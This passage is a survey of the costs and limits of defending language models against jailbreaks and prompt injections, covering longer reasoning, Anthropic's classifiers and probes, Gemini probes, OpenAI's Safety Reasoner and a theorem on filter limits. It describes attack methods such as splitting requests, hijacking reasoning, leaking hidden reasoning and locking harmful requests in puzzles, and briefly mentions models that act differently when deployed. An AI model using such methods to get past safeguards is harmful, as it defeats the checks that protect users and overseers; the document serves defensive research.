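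*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) lists four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack. There must be rules about what the model may do, and it must be able to tell instructions apart from other text, know the rules, and apply them to unfamiliar cases. Longer reasoning helps only with applying the rules to unfamiliar cases. The researchers compare the model to a judge, who may rule better with more time to think but still depends on a clearly written law.

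### Clear rules and ambiguous ones

Zaremba and colleagues tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models, without training them against the attacks. In the simplest tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore everything inside a marked block of text, which is a clear rule, so anyone can check whether the model broke it. The attacker controlled the block and tried to get a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the right answer plus one.

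The researchers plotted the attacker's resources against the model's reasoning compute. At any fixed level of attacker resources, the attack success rate on these tasks tended towards zero as reasoning compute grew. It also fell to zero in most tests where the attacker planted instructions in a web page. A little more reasoning sometimes helped the attacker at first. In one attack, the goal was to make the model answer with seven times the correct number, and a model that barely reasoned could not follow the attacker's instructions well enough to do so.

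Longer reasoning protected the model much less against requests for harmful help. In one test, a second model had up to 25 attempts to get an answer, rewriting the request after each failure. It usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues think the target was often following its rules when it answered. The rules may allow an answer to a rewritten request that shows no bad purpose, but the automated judge scored that answer against the original request.

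If they are right, some of these "successes" gave the attacker nothing the rules forbid. An attacker may still find the permitted information useful, and more reasoning cannot close a gap in the rules. The provider would have to tighten the rules, which would mean refusing more honest users.

Longer reasoning did help against a fixed collection of 35 known jailbreaks, which the researchers applied to 60 forbidden requests. They averaged the scores of the worst tenth of the answers to each request, and this average improved almost steadily as reasoning compute increased. These jailbreaks could not adapt to the model's answers, so the rewriting attack is a better guide to what a determined attacker could do.

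### What the attacker's axis measured

The attacker's resources were different in each test:

| Attack | Resource that the researchers varied |
|---|---|
| Filling the prompt with misleading examples | Prompt tokens |
| Rewriting the attack after each failure | Attempts |
| Optimising the model's numerical input directly | Optimisation steps, or number of inputs optimised |
| Planting instructions in a web page | Number of planted instructions |

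None of these measures of attacker effort is in the same unit as reasoning compute. The target model has to process every prompt token, so a longer prompt also increases the defender's compute. The number of attempts doesn't include the compute used by the model that writes them. Optimising the input requires access to the model's parameters, which OpenAI's customers don't have. The plots show that attackers often needed more of some resource when the model reasoned for longer, but we can't use them to calculate how much extra compute an attacker needs for each extra unit the defender uses.

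A test with human attackers comes closer to measuring how much effort an attack takes. Forty people attacked o1-preview at five reasoning levels without knowing which level they faced. They tried to get answers that broke OpenAI's rules on four subjects, including extremism and self-harm, until they had 20 working prompts for each level. The researchers then tried each prompt at the other levels.

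| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. With 20 successes per level, each average is uncertain by roughly 20% either way, which is too imprecise to distinguish the three middle levels. The level numbers don't show how much compute each level used. If level 5 used more than about twice as much compute as level 1, the attackers' effort grew more slowly than the defender's.

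The provider does not fully control how long the model reasons. Some attacks cut the reasoning short, which worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview, though a provider can watch for answers with suspiciously little reasoning. Some attackers instead lengthen the reasoning to waste compute. At every level but the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases.

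### Budget forcing

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran similar tests on 12 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of the reasoning with budget forcing, which sets a target number of reasoning tokens, in this case from 100 to 16,000. At the target, the software ends the reasoning and prompts for a final answer. If the model starts to finish early, the software adds "Wait" to make it continue.

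With the largest reasoning budget, the model QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of prompt injections, up from 35% with the smallest. It also kept a secret in its instructions about 80% of the time, up from about 60%. On 450 harmful requests, however, the models' refusal rates barely changed. Qwen3 (8B) refused about 70% at every budget.

This fits the distinction between clear and ambiguous rules. In the first two tests, the prompt specified what to ignore or keep secret, whereas in the test with harmful requests, the models had to judge what was harmful. The flat refusal rate shows that more reasoning did not make them refuse requests they would otherwise have accepted. But these requests were stated plainly, without a jailbreak, so the result is only indirect evidence about requests that hide their purpose.

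Even QwQ-32B's improvement is far from exponential. It resisted 35% of injections with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. If each further 100 tokens had given it another independent 35% chance of resisting, almost no injections would have succeeded at 16,000 tokens.

### What 160 times the reasoning costs

A model with 32 billion parameters uses about 6 trillion FLOPs to write 100 reasoning tokens and about 1 quadrillion to write 16,000, assuming two FLOPs per parameter per token. Total compute rises by a smaller factor because the model also processes the prompt and the answer. With a 600-token prompt and a 400-token answer, the total token count goes from 1,100 to 17,000, about 15 times as many. At 100 tokens per second, the reasoning takes 160 seconds instead of one.

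Suppose the imaginary service's one-cent answers already include 100 reasoning tokens, and that cost rises in proportion to total tokens. Raising the budget to 16,000 reasoning tokens would raise the cost of an answer to about 15.5 cents, adding $145,000 a day for a million queries. If a harmful request works on 30% of attempts at either budget, the attacker still needs an average of 3.3 attempts. If the price stays at one cent, the attacker's cost doesn't change, so the marginal cost ratio is zero. If the provider passes the cost on, the attacker's cost per success rises from about 3 cents to 52 cents, but honest customers also pay 15 times as much.

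For prompt injections, a fall in the success rate from 65% to 25% would raise the average number of attempts an attacker needs from 1.5 to 4. That is a small gain for 160 times as many reasoning tokens.

Longer reasoning makes more sense as a defence when the provider already has another reason to use it. Zaremba and colleagues note that it improves a model's general performance, whereas many defences reduce it. If a customer wants 16,000 tokens of reasoning on a hard engineering problem, any protection that comes with them takes no extra compute. A provider can also reserve long reasoning for queries where mistakes would be especially dangerous. The evidence gives little reason to lengthen it on every query just to stop jailbreaks.

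### When the attacker can read the reasoning

The results so far are based only on the final answer, but open models and some commercial services also show users the reasoning. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning for harmful or secret content, robustness fell as the reasoning budget grew, by 20% to 40% on harmful requests. On prompt injections, one 14-billion-parameter model's robustness fell from about 90% to under 20%.

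They explain this with the same formula as for repeated attempts, applied to tokens. If each token has at least a chance p of revealing something harmful, given that no earlier token has, the chance that it happens somewhere in L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L.

If p is one in 10,000, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The smaller drop on harmful requests suggests that the actual risk varies a lot between requests, and that some reasoning stays harmless at any length.

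The harm from text that appears only in the reasoning depends on what the attacker wants. A planted instruction usually does no damage if the final answer ignores it. But a password is exposed even if it appears only in the reasoning, and instructions for doing something dangerous are as useful there as in the answer. For jailbreaks, a provider that shows the reasoning may therefore pay for more tokens and give the attacker more help.

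Hiding the reasoning reduces this risk but does not remove it. In a Gray Swan competition, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. A model that can use other software while it reasons may also do harm before it answers. When Wu and colleagues simulated this, one model's resistance to unsafe actions fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

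### Do robust models gain more?

In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) try to explain why extra compute helps in some cases and not others. Their Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, or RICH, holds that it helps more when the model's training data resembles the components of the attack. A model that misreads an input can't apply a rule to it correctly, however long it reasons. As an example, they cite a version of o1 that reads images. Pictures altered to fool other models fooled it 46% of the time, and still did 39% of the time at the highest reasoning level tested.

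All their tests used models that read images. Three related models had received different amounts of training against altered pictures. The researchers told each model to trust a written description over the picture, and added compute by repeating a correct description up to five times. They then counted how many optimisation steps an attacker with full access to the model needed to make it give a chosen wrong answer:

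| Training against altered pictures | Steps with no description | Steps with five repetitions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 | 1.2-fold |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 | 1.4-fold |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 63.2 | 2.5-fold |

Repeating random text on one picture helped much less, so the benefit did not come merely from a longer prompt.

The other tests support the hypothesis less clearly. On 200 altered pictures, asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points in models with no such training, 9.5 in those with light training and 11 in those with heavy training. Only the last two gains were statistically significant, but the differences between the three gains are small for a sample of 200.

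McDonald and colleagues also forced a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model to write thousands of tokens about each picture. This helped substantially only after they had trained the part that processes images to resist attacks. But the versions whose training put the most weight on attacks did well with hardly any reasoning and gained little from more, which the researchers suggest is because training had already provided most of the available benefit. Extra reasoning may therefore help more as a model becomes more robust, then help less once few mistakes are left to correct.

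These results may not carry over to jailbreaks in text. If they do, a provider should train its model to recognise disguised requests before spending compute on longer reasoning.

### Why later reasoning changes so little

A more direct explanation for the flat refusal rates is that the refusal decision is mostly fixed before the model writes any reasoning. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a probe on a model's activations at the first reasoning token to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. The probe was 76% to 88% accurate across four open models, with refusals and compliant answers weighted equally.

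Some requests are easy to classify at once, so this does not prove that the reasoning is useless. The researchers therefore cut the reasoning off after 20% of its natural length and generated eight final answers from that point, which usually agreed on whether to refuse. In another test, between 70% and 97% of prompts got the same majority outcome with reasoning on as with it off.

Where reasoning changed the outcome, no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three became more willing to answer both kinds, and the fourth became more likely to refuse both. Forcing the models to reason past their natural stopping point did not help.

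Adding safety reminders to the reasoning caused a similar problem. On Olmo 3 (7B), one such defence cut compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to 30.7%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 21.2% to 49.1%. STAIR, the reasoning defence that did worse than TRACE despite using more tokens, cut compliance with harmful requests on Qwen3 (8B) from 86.9% to 53.8%, but raised refusals of harmless ones from 6.0% to 45.3%.

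Ri and colleagues tested fairly small models, and larger ones may reconsider their decisions more often.

### Tests on newer models

Several commercial models let the user choose a reasoning effort, which gives researchers a simple way to repeat these tests. The table shows attack success rates from three of them:

| Model and attack | Minimal | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, jailbreak | 72% | 76% | – | 68% |
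| GPT-5, jailbreak | 14% | 23% | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, prompt injection, 1 attempt | – | 19.4% | 18.3% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, prompt injection, 10 attempts | – | 48.4% | 45.0% | 43.6% |

The GPT-5-mini figures come from *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) and cover only 50 requests, so the gap between minimal and high effort amounts to only two requests. In *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026), attacks on GPT-5 worked more often at low effort than at minimal effort, but never at medium. Such a sudden drop could mean that a separate safeguard was blocking the requests.

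In the most recent results, from *Climbing the Hill* (2026), raising GPT-5.6-Terra's reasoning effort from low to high increased the average number of attempts per success from about 5.2 to 5.7, assuming attempts are independent. This is a much smaller gain than QwQ-32B's, even though both tests used prompt injections. The attacking model had not trained against the high setting, so an attacker who adapted to it might remove even that gain.

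Other tests gave mixed results. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) found that medium reasoning effort substantially reduced the success of attacks on GPT-5.4-mini, though not to zero, and those attacks were not tuned to that setting either. In *Strong but Brittle* (2025), two jailbreaks worked on OpenAI's open gpt-oss models more than 85% of the time at low, medium and high effort. VentureBeat reports that, with Anthropic's other safeguards running, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.8 controlling a browser succeeded 0.5% of the time with reasoning on and 0% with it off. Without those safeguards, the rate with reasoning on was 31.5%, so the safeguards mattered far more than the reasoning setting.

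The best result for reasoning comes from *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025). An attack that adapts over several turns of conversation worked on 97% of requests to Kimi K2 but only 42% of requests to Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons before it answers. If all requests were equally hard, the attacker would need about six times as many attempts to get back to 97%. The two models are separate releases, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, an attack designed for reasoning models worked on Kimi K2 Thinking 100% of the time.

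More reasoning can help a jailbreak succeed. Fortune (2025) describes a study in which one attack's success rate rose from 27% with minimal reasoning to 51% with reasoning of natural length and at least 80% with extended reasoning. The attack fills the reasoning with harmless material, so the model did not use the extra tokens to check the request.

Better training has produced a clearer gain than higher effort settings. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. If attempts are independent, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average to succeed, up from 2.4. The provider runs that training once, whereas longer reasoning adds compute to every query.

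## Checker models and cascades

A provider can run a second model just to recognise harmful exchanges, instead of making the guarded model reason for longer. This checker can be much smaller than the model it guards, and a checker that needs a lot of compute does not have to read all the traffic. With these two methods, the compute Anthropic's checkers needed fell by a factor of almost 30 in about a year, according to its published figures.

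### Two checkers and a written set of rules

Sharma and colleagues described the first version, Constitutional Classifiers, in January 2025. One checker reads the prompt. Another reads the answer while the model writes it and, after each token, estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the rules for chemical weapons let the model explain school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes example prompts and answers on both allowed and forbidden subjects. The researchers add translations, paraphrases and disguised versions, then train the checkers on the full set. The provider can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new examples.

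The prototype that withstood 3,000 hours of attacks refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was useless as a product. A later version, with smaller checkers and a longer list of permitted subjects, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a statistically insignificant increase. The checkers reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of 23 attempts to succeed once, instead of 1.2.

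In a sample of prompts from the people who attacked the prototype, 14% succeeded against the model's own training alone. Adding the prompt checker cut this to 2%, and adding the answer checker as well cut it to 0.5%.

When a checker runs while the model is writing, the user has already seen the beginning of the answer by the time the checker reacts. In 1.17% of attacks, the later version stopped the answer only after it had revealed something harmful. A bug in the prototype also let through up to 128 more tokens after the checker flagged an answer, and the researchers at first mistook this for a universal jailbreak.

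### Where the 23.7% comes from

The later version's published overhead is 23.7%. This is a ratio of prices, not a measurement of computation. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, and found an average of 19,323 tokens in the prompt and 607 in the answer. They then applied Anthropic's API prices to the tokens each model would read and write. With the list prices of the time, the calculation comes out like this:

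| Model | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the guarded model | 19,323 at $3 per million | 607 at $15 per million | 6.71 cents |
| Both checkers, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19,930 at $0.80 per million | 1 at $4 per million | 1.59 cents |

The ratio is 23.8%, close to the published figure. The checkers read almost as many tokens as the guarded model handles, so nearly all the saving comes from using a cheaper model. By the same method, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself for both checks would add 89%, or about 100% if it wrote out its reasoning before each verdict.

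The overhead also depends on the lengths of the prompts and answers. Most of the cost of these exchanges comes from reading their long prompts. With a 600-token prompt and a 400-token answer, the guarded model would cost 0.78 cents and the checkers 0.08 cents, an overhead of only 10%. The percentage is small because the checkers read the answer at the low input price, while the guarded model writes it at the high output price.

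The calculation assumes that prices follow computation and that the answer checker reads each finished answer once. In practice, the checker reads the answer as the model writes it.

### A week of public attacks

In February 2025, Anthropic let members of the public attack a version that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's announcement, 339 people sent more than 300,000 messages over an estimated 3,700 hours. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

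The participants' attempts would have cost about $3,000 at one cent per message, and their time would have been worth $370,000 at a hypothetical $100 an hour. The winner used only part of this effort, but the total is a better guide to how much searching it took to find one universal jailbreak.

The test made some things easier for attackers than normal. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the answer out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the checkers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and train the checkers on new attacks.

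### One checker for the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a January 2026 follow-up paper by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, identifies a weakness in the first design. The answer checker never saw the prompt, so attackers could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt.

The researchers replaced the two checkers with a single exchange checker. It reads the prompt, then the answer in batches of tokens, with the prompt still in its context. An answer about "food flavourings" may look harmless until it is read alongside a prompt that uses the phrase as code for dangerous chemicals.

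To compare the old and new designs, paid testers looked for jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours each to find. One of the 2 worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

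The exchange checker needed 50% more computation than the old pair of checkers. The old pair used a smaller model to check the answers, while the exchange checker used a model the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku for everything.

Attackers who got past the old design often received worse answers. One jailbreak cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues do not find this very reassuring, because the wide range suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that degrade answers less.

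Worse answers matter most when the attacker can't correct mistakes. In the 2025 paper on the first design, Sharma and colleagues imagine a project with 50 steps, all of which must succeed. They assume that each step works 95% of the time with help from an unguarded model. Their assumptions for the guarded prototype, based on its most successful attacker, imply 77%. If the attacker gets only one try at each step, the chance of completing the project falls from 7.7% to about two in a million. But an attacker who notices a failed step and can repeat it needs an average of 1.3 tries per step instead of 1.05. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers could recover from some errors.

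### A cheap check before an expensive one

To reduce the cost of the exchange checker, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues turned it into a cascade. A small checker reads all the traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one, which decides whether to block them. The average cost per exchange is

cost of checking = first-stage cost + escalation rate × second-stage cost.

The escalation rate is the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. A false alarm at this stage uses some extra computation but does not block the user, so the provider can set the first checker to flag anything remotely suspicious. A small model that would make too many mistakes as the only checker can still work as the first stage.

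In the first cascade, the second stage was a checker built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first was about a third as large and as costly. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433 units.

The cascade uses 43% as much compute as running the larger checker on everything, a 2.3-fold reduction. The first stage alone uses 33.3% as much, which is 77% of the cascade's total and matches the share the paper reports.

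The cascade's reported compute saving was 5.4-fold compared with the original exchange checker. The newer second-stage checker alone would have given a threefold saving, so the formula predicts 3 × 2.3, or 6.9-fold. The inputs are approximate, and small changes to them remove the gap. For example, a first stage that used 43% as much compute as the second, with 13% escalation, would match both the 77% and the 5.4-fold saving.

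Once the first stage uses most of the compute, lowering the escalation rate saves little. Halving it from 10% to 5% would cut the total by only 12%. Even with no escalation, the cascade would use a third as much compute as running the larger checker on everything, so a much bigger saving requires a first stage that uses much less compute.

The cascade resisted attacks about as well as the exchange checker had. Testers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, and no tester got all eight questions answered in about as much detail as an unguarded model would give. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert testers outside this bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results therefore underestimate what a well-equipped group can do, as do AISI's automated attacks on two deployed classifiers, which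 used only a few hundred dollars' worth of queries each.

### Why a probe is nearly free

A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. The model needs these numbers to choose its next word, so a checker that uses them does not have to process the text again. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

estimated chance of harm = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b).

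The a's are the activations, the w's are weights the probe learns in training, and b is a learned constant. The function σ turns any total into a number between 0 and 1.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. The probe does one multiplication and one addition per activation, so it uses about 377,000 FLOPs per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). A separate checker with 4 billion parameters uses about 8 billion FLOPs per token, which is 21,000 times as many.

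A guarded model with 27 billion parameters uses about 54 billion FLOPs per token. The separate checker adds 15% overhead, while the probe adds 0.0007%. For the imaginary service that spends $10,000 a day on answers, the checker would cost about $1,500 a day and the probe 7 cents.

Training a probe to judge an answer in progress is harder than running one. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, even if only the end is harmful. Ordinary training would therefore push the probe to treat a harmless opening as suspicious whenever something harmful followed. The researchers instead gave the most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd word would not trigger it. Each change helped, and using both worked best.

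*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that a linear probe performed about as well as a separate checker 2% of the guarded model's size. The improved probe did better than the cascade's small first-stage checker and almost as well as the checker built from Claude Haiku 4.5. With activations from every layer, it missed about 1.4% of attacks. However, the test used about 7,000 recorded exchanges, so the attackers could not adapt to the probe. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate checkers did, which is less of a problem for a first stage than for a checker that blocks users directly.

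A provider has to train a new probe for each model it wants to guard. A company that builds on another provider's API usually can't use a probe because it has no access to the model's activations.

### What the four systems cost and stopped

In Anthropic's final design, a probe scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a checker built from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the checker's at 45%. The combination did better than either alone, and better than two separate checkers, whose mistakes overlapped more.

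Anthropic tried this system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal, which is fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the system uses on average 0.055 times the compute of the second stage. The earlier cascade used 0.433 times, or 7.9 times as much as the new system, which matches the roughly eightfold saving the paper reports.

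| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer checkers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange checker | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and checker | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

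The compute column is relative to the first system's overhead, not to the compute used to produce an answer. Anthropic estimates that the last system, listed at 3.5, adds roughly 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The same checker would add a larger percentage to a model that takes less compute to run.

The last system's one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, out of an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and did not work on all eight questions. But finding only one vulnerability is weak evidence that this system is the strongest. If it were no better than the first, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. If it were only as good as the two-stage cascade, they would have found one or none about half the time.

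The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first. Chance alone would produce an improvement that large less than 5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that reading the whole exchange helps, although Anthropic also changed the guarded models, half the questions and the rewards between tests.

Anthropic describes the last system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but that 0.38% came from only 5,000 conversations. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third. The two-stage cascade had a lower refusal rate than the system that replaced it.

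### The bill on the imaginary service

Suppose the first system has a 24% overhead on the imaginary service, which answers a million queries a day at one cent each. Each false refusal again costs the provider 50 cents. Treating all the refusals in the table as false, the daily costs are:

| System | Computation | False refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checkers | $2,400 | $365 | $2,765 |
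| Exchange checker | $3,600 | $190 | $3,790 |
| Two-stage cascade | $667 | $180 | $847 |
| Probe, then probe and checker | $84 | $250 | $334 |

False refusals cost more than computation only in the last system. Reducing its computation further would save at most $84 a day, while halving its false refusals would save $125 a day.

At one cent per query, the attacker's average cost of finding a high-risk vulnerability rises from $535 with separate checkers to $1,130 with the exchange checker. The defender pays an extra $1,200 a day, not counting false refusals, so the marginal cost ratio is about 0.5. In the earlier example, doubling the number of altered copies from ten to twenty had a ratio of 0.00016. That example priced a single successful request, whereas these vulnerabilities can be reused, but the gap is still very large. The attacker's figures leave out the testers' time, which would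 cost far more than their queries.

The next two changes reduce the defender's compute without making attacks noticeably easier, so a ratio of each side's extra compute no longer describes them. Most of the improvement came from using compute more selectively rather than using more of it.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has also put probes into the public versions of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to separate from legitimate traffic because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions. The probes in these tests read only the prompts.

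Google's cascade uses two thresholds. The probe allows prompts that score below the lower one, blocks those that score above the higher one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to act as a checker. In Anthropic's system, a high probe score always sends the prompt to the second checker. Google's arrangement saves computation on obvious attacks, but it blocks an honest user's prompt without a second check if the probe score is very high.

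Kramár and colleagues compared checkers by a weighted error rate that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had an error rate of 2.04%, and their selected probe had 2.64% with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. When the probe passed 8% of prompts to Flash, the error rate was lower than for either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

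They also report that a cascade can beat Flash with roughly a fiftieth of the compute. If all prompts took the same compute to check, passing 8% of them on to Flash would use about a twelfth of the compute needed to send them all. Using only a fiftieth would mean passing on about 2%, or passing on prompts much shorter than average. Prompts in these tests ranged from short questions to about a million tokens, so the share of prompts passed on may be a poor guide to the share of compute.

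The probe and Flash have similar overall error rates but differ widely on particular kinds of prompt. On a set of known jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. When another model had worked the harmful request into a story, the probe missed 42% and Flash 21%. The probe also raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, compared with 0.3% for Flash. Used alone on a million such prompts a day, the probe would wrongly block 7,000.

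The simplest probes failed almost completely on very long prompts. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in large amounts of harmless code, because the few harmful tokens hardly changed the average. Training on long prompts solved most of this problem but took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues had similar success training only on short prompts, using a probe that scores each prompt by its most suspicious short stretch of text. This probe missed 3% of the hidden attacks.

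Anthropic argues that a model's activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final answer, but Kramár and colleagues say that their own techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Anthropic's human testers had time to adapt, but they faced a probe and a checker together, so we can't tell from their results how well the probe would resist attacks alone.

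### OpenAI's topic filter and the 16% figure

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a cascade for biology. Small, fast classifiers first pick out content related to biology, whether or not it looks like an attack. A larger model called Safety Reasoner then checks that content against OpenAI's written policy and reasons about whether to allow it.

A topic filter can flag a jailbreak without recognising its disguise, as long as the subject is still visible. But it also sends every legitimate biology question to the second stage, so the escalation rate can't fall much below the share of traffic that concerns biology. If a review uses half as much compute as an answer, and 2% of a general chatbot's traffic concerns biology, the second stage adds 1% overhead. On a service for biologists, where almost every question goes to review, that overhead approaches 50%, and the filter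 saves almost no compute.

In some launches up to October 2025, safety reasoning took up to 16% of OpenAI's total compute, an overhead of as much as 19% on everything else (16 ÷ 84). That figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 1%, which covers one group of weapons-related subjects. OpenAI also uses Safety Reasoner for self-harm, generated images and its video model Sora 2, where it checks outputs repeatedly while the system produces them.

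The 16% was the top of a range, partly because OpenAI often introduces new models with strict policies and relatively large amounts of safety computation, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. Because Safety Reasoner reads the policy each time, OpenAI can change the rules faster than it could retrain a classifier. Apart from the computation it takes, this kind of checker can also be less accurate than classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples, as OpenAI found with gpt-oss-safeguard, the open version.

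OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait for it. This doesn't reduce the computation, and a user may read part of a harmful answer before the system intervenes.

Providers are also adding checks that have little to do with jailbreaks. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever the publicly available model uses tools. OpenAI acknowledges that this has a "significant compute cost". Because this monitoring looks for misbehaviour by the model itself, a provider's safety checks can use more compute overall even while stopping jailbreaks takes less.

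## What small checkers miss and what extra layers add

A checker or probe saves money by doing much less computation than the model it guards. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that for some models, no filter that uses so much less computation than the model can reliably pick out harmful prompts. A provider can run several imperfect checks so that one may catch what another misses, but an extra check helps less the more often it misses the same attacks as the others.

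### The theorem on prompt filters

The filter in the theorem reads each prompt and either rejects it or passes it to the model. It has to accept almost all innocent prompts, and it can't look inside the model. Ball and colleagues prove that, for some models, it is easy to write prompts that produce harmful output but that no filter running much faster than the model can tell from innocent ones.

An earlier version, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), gives two reasons for assuming that the filter is weaker than the model. A developer with the resources for an equally powerful filter might as well train a new model and use that instead. The developer would also have to make sure that filter was safe.

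The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which take little work to create but a long time to solve. In the best-known kind, r is a random number, n is the product of two large secret primes, and the solution is

r^(2^t) mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square r about t times. Extra chips don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut. If t is a billion and n has 2,048 binary digits, the shortcut takes only a few thousand multiplications.

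The theorem assumes that solvers have no shortcut of their own, which nobody has proved. It also assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers routinely rely on assumptions like these.

In the proof, the harmful request is locked inside a puzzle that looks like random noise, which replaces the random choices used to write an innocent prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but a much faster filter does not, and without the solution it cannot distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

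A related theorem covers filters that, like smoothing, edit prompts instead of rejecting them. It applies to any kind of edit that a watermark (a hidden signal in a text) could survive.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that such models exist, not that any provider runs one. The model in the proof has a special mode in which it looks for a hidden puzzle, solves it and follows the result. Ball and colleagues cite research on models that behave differently in training and in use as evidence that unusual harmful modes can arise, but they acknowledge that those models don't work like the one in their proof. The theorem rules out a single low-compute filter that a regulator could guarantee would work on every possible model, but it doesn't show that a particular provider's prompt filter fails.

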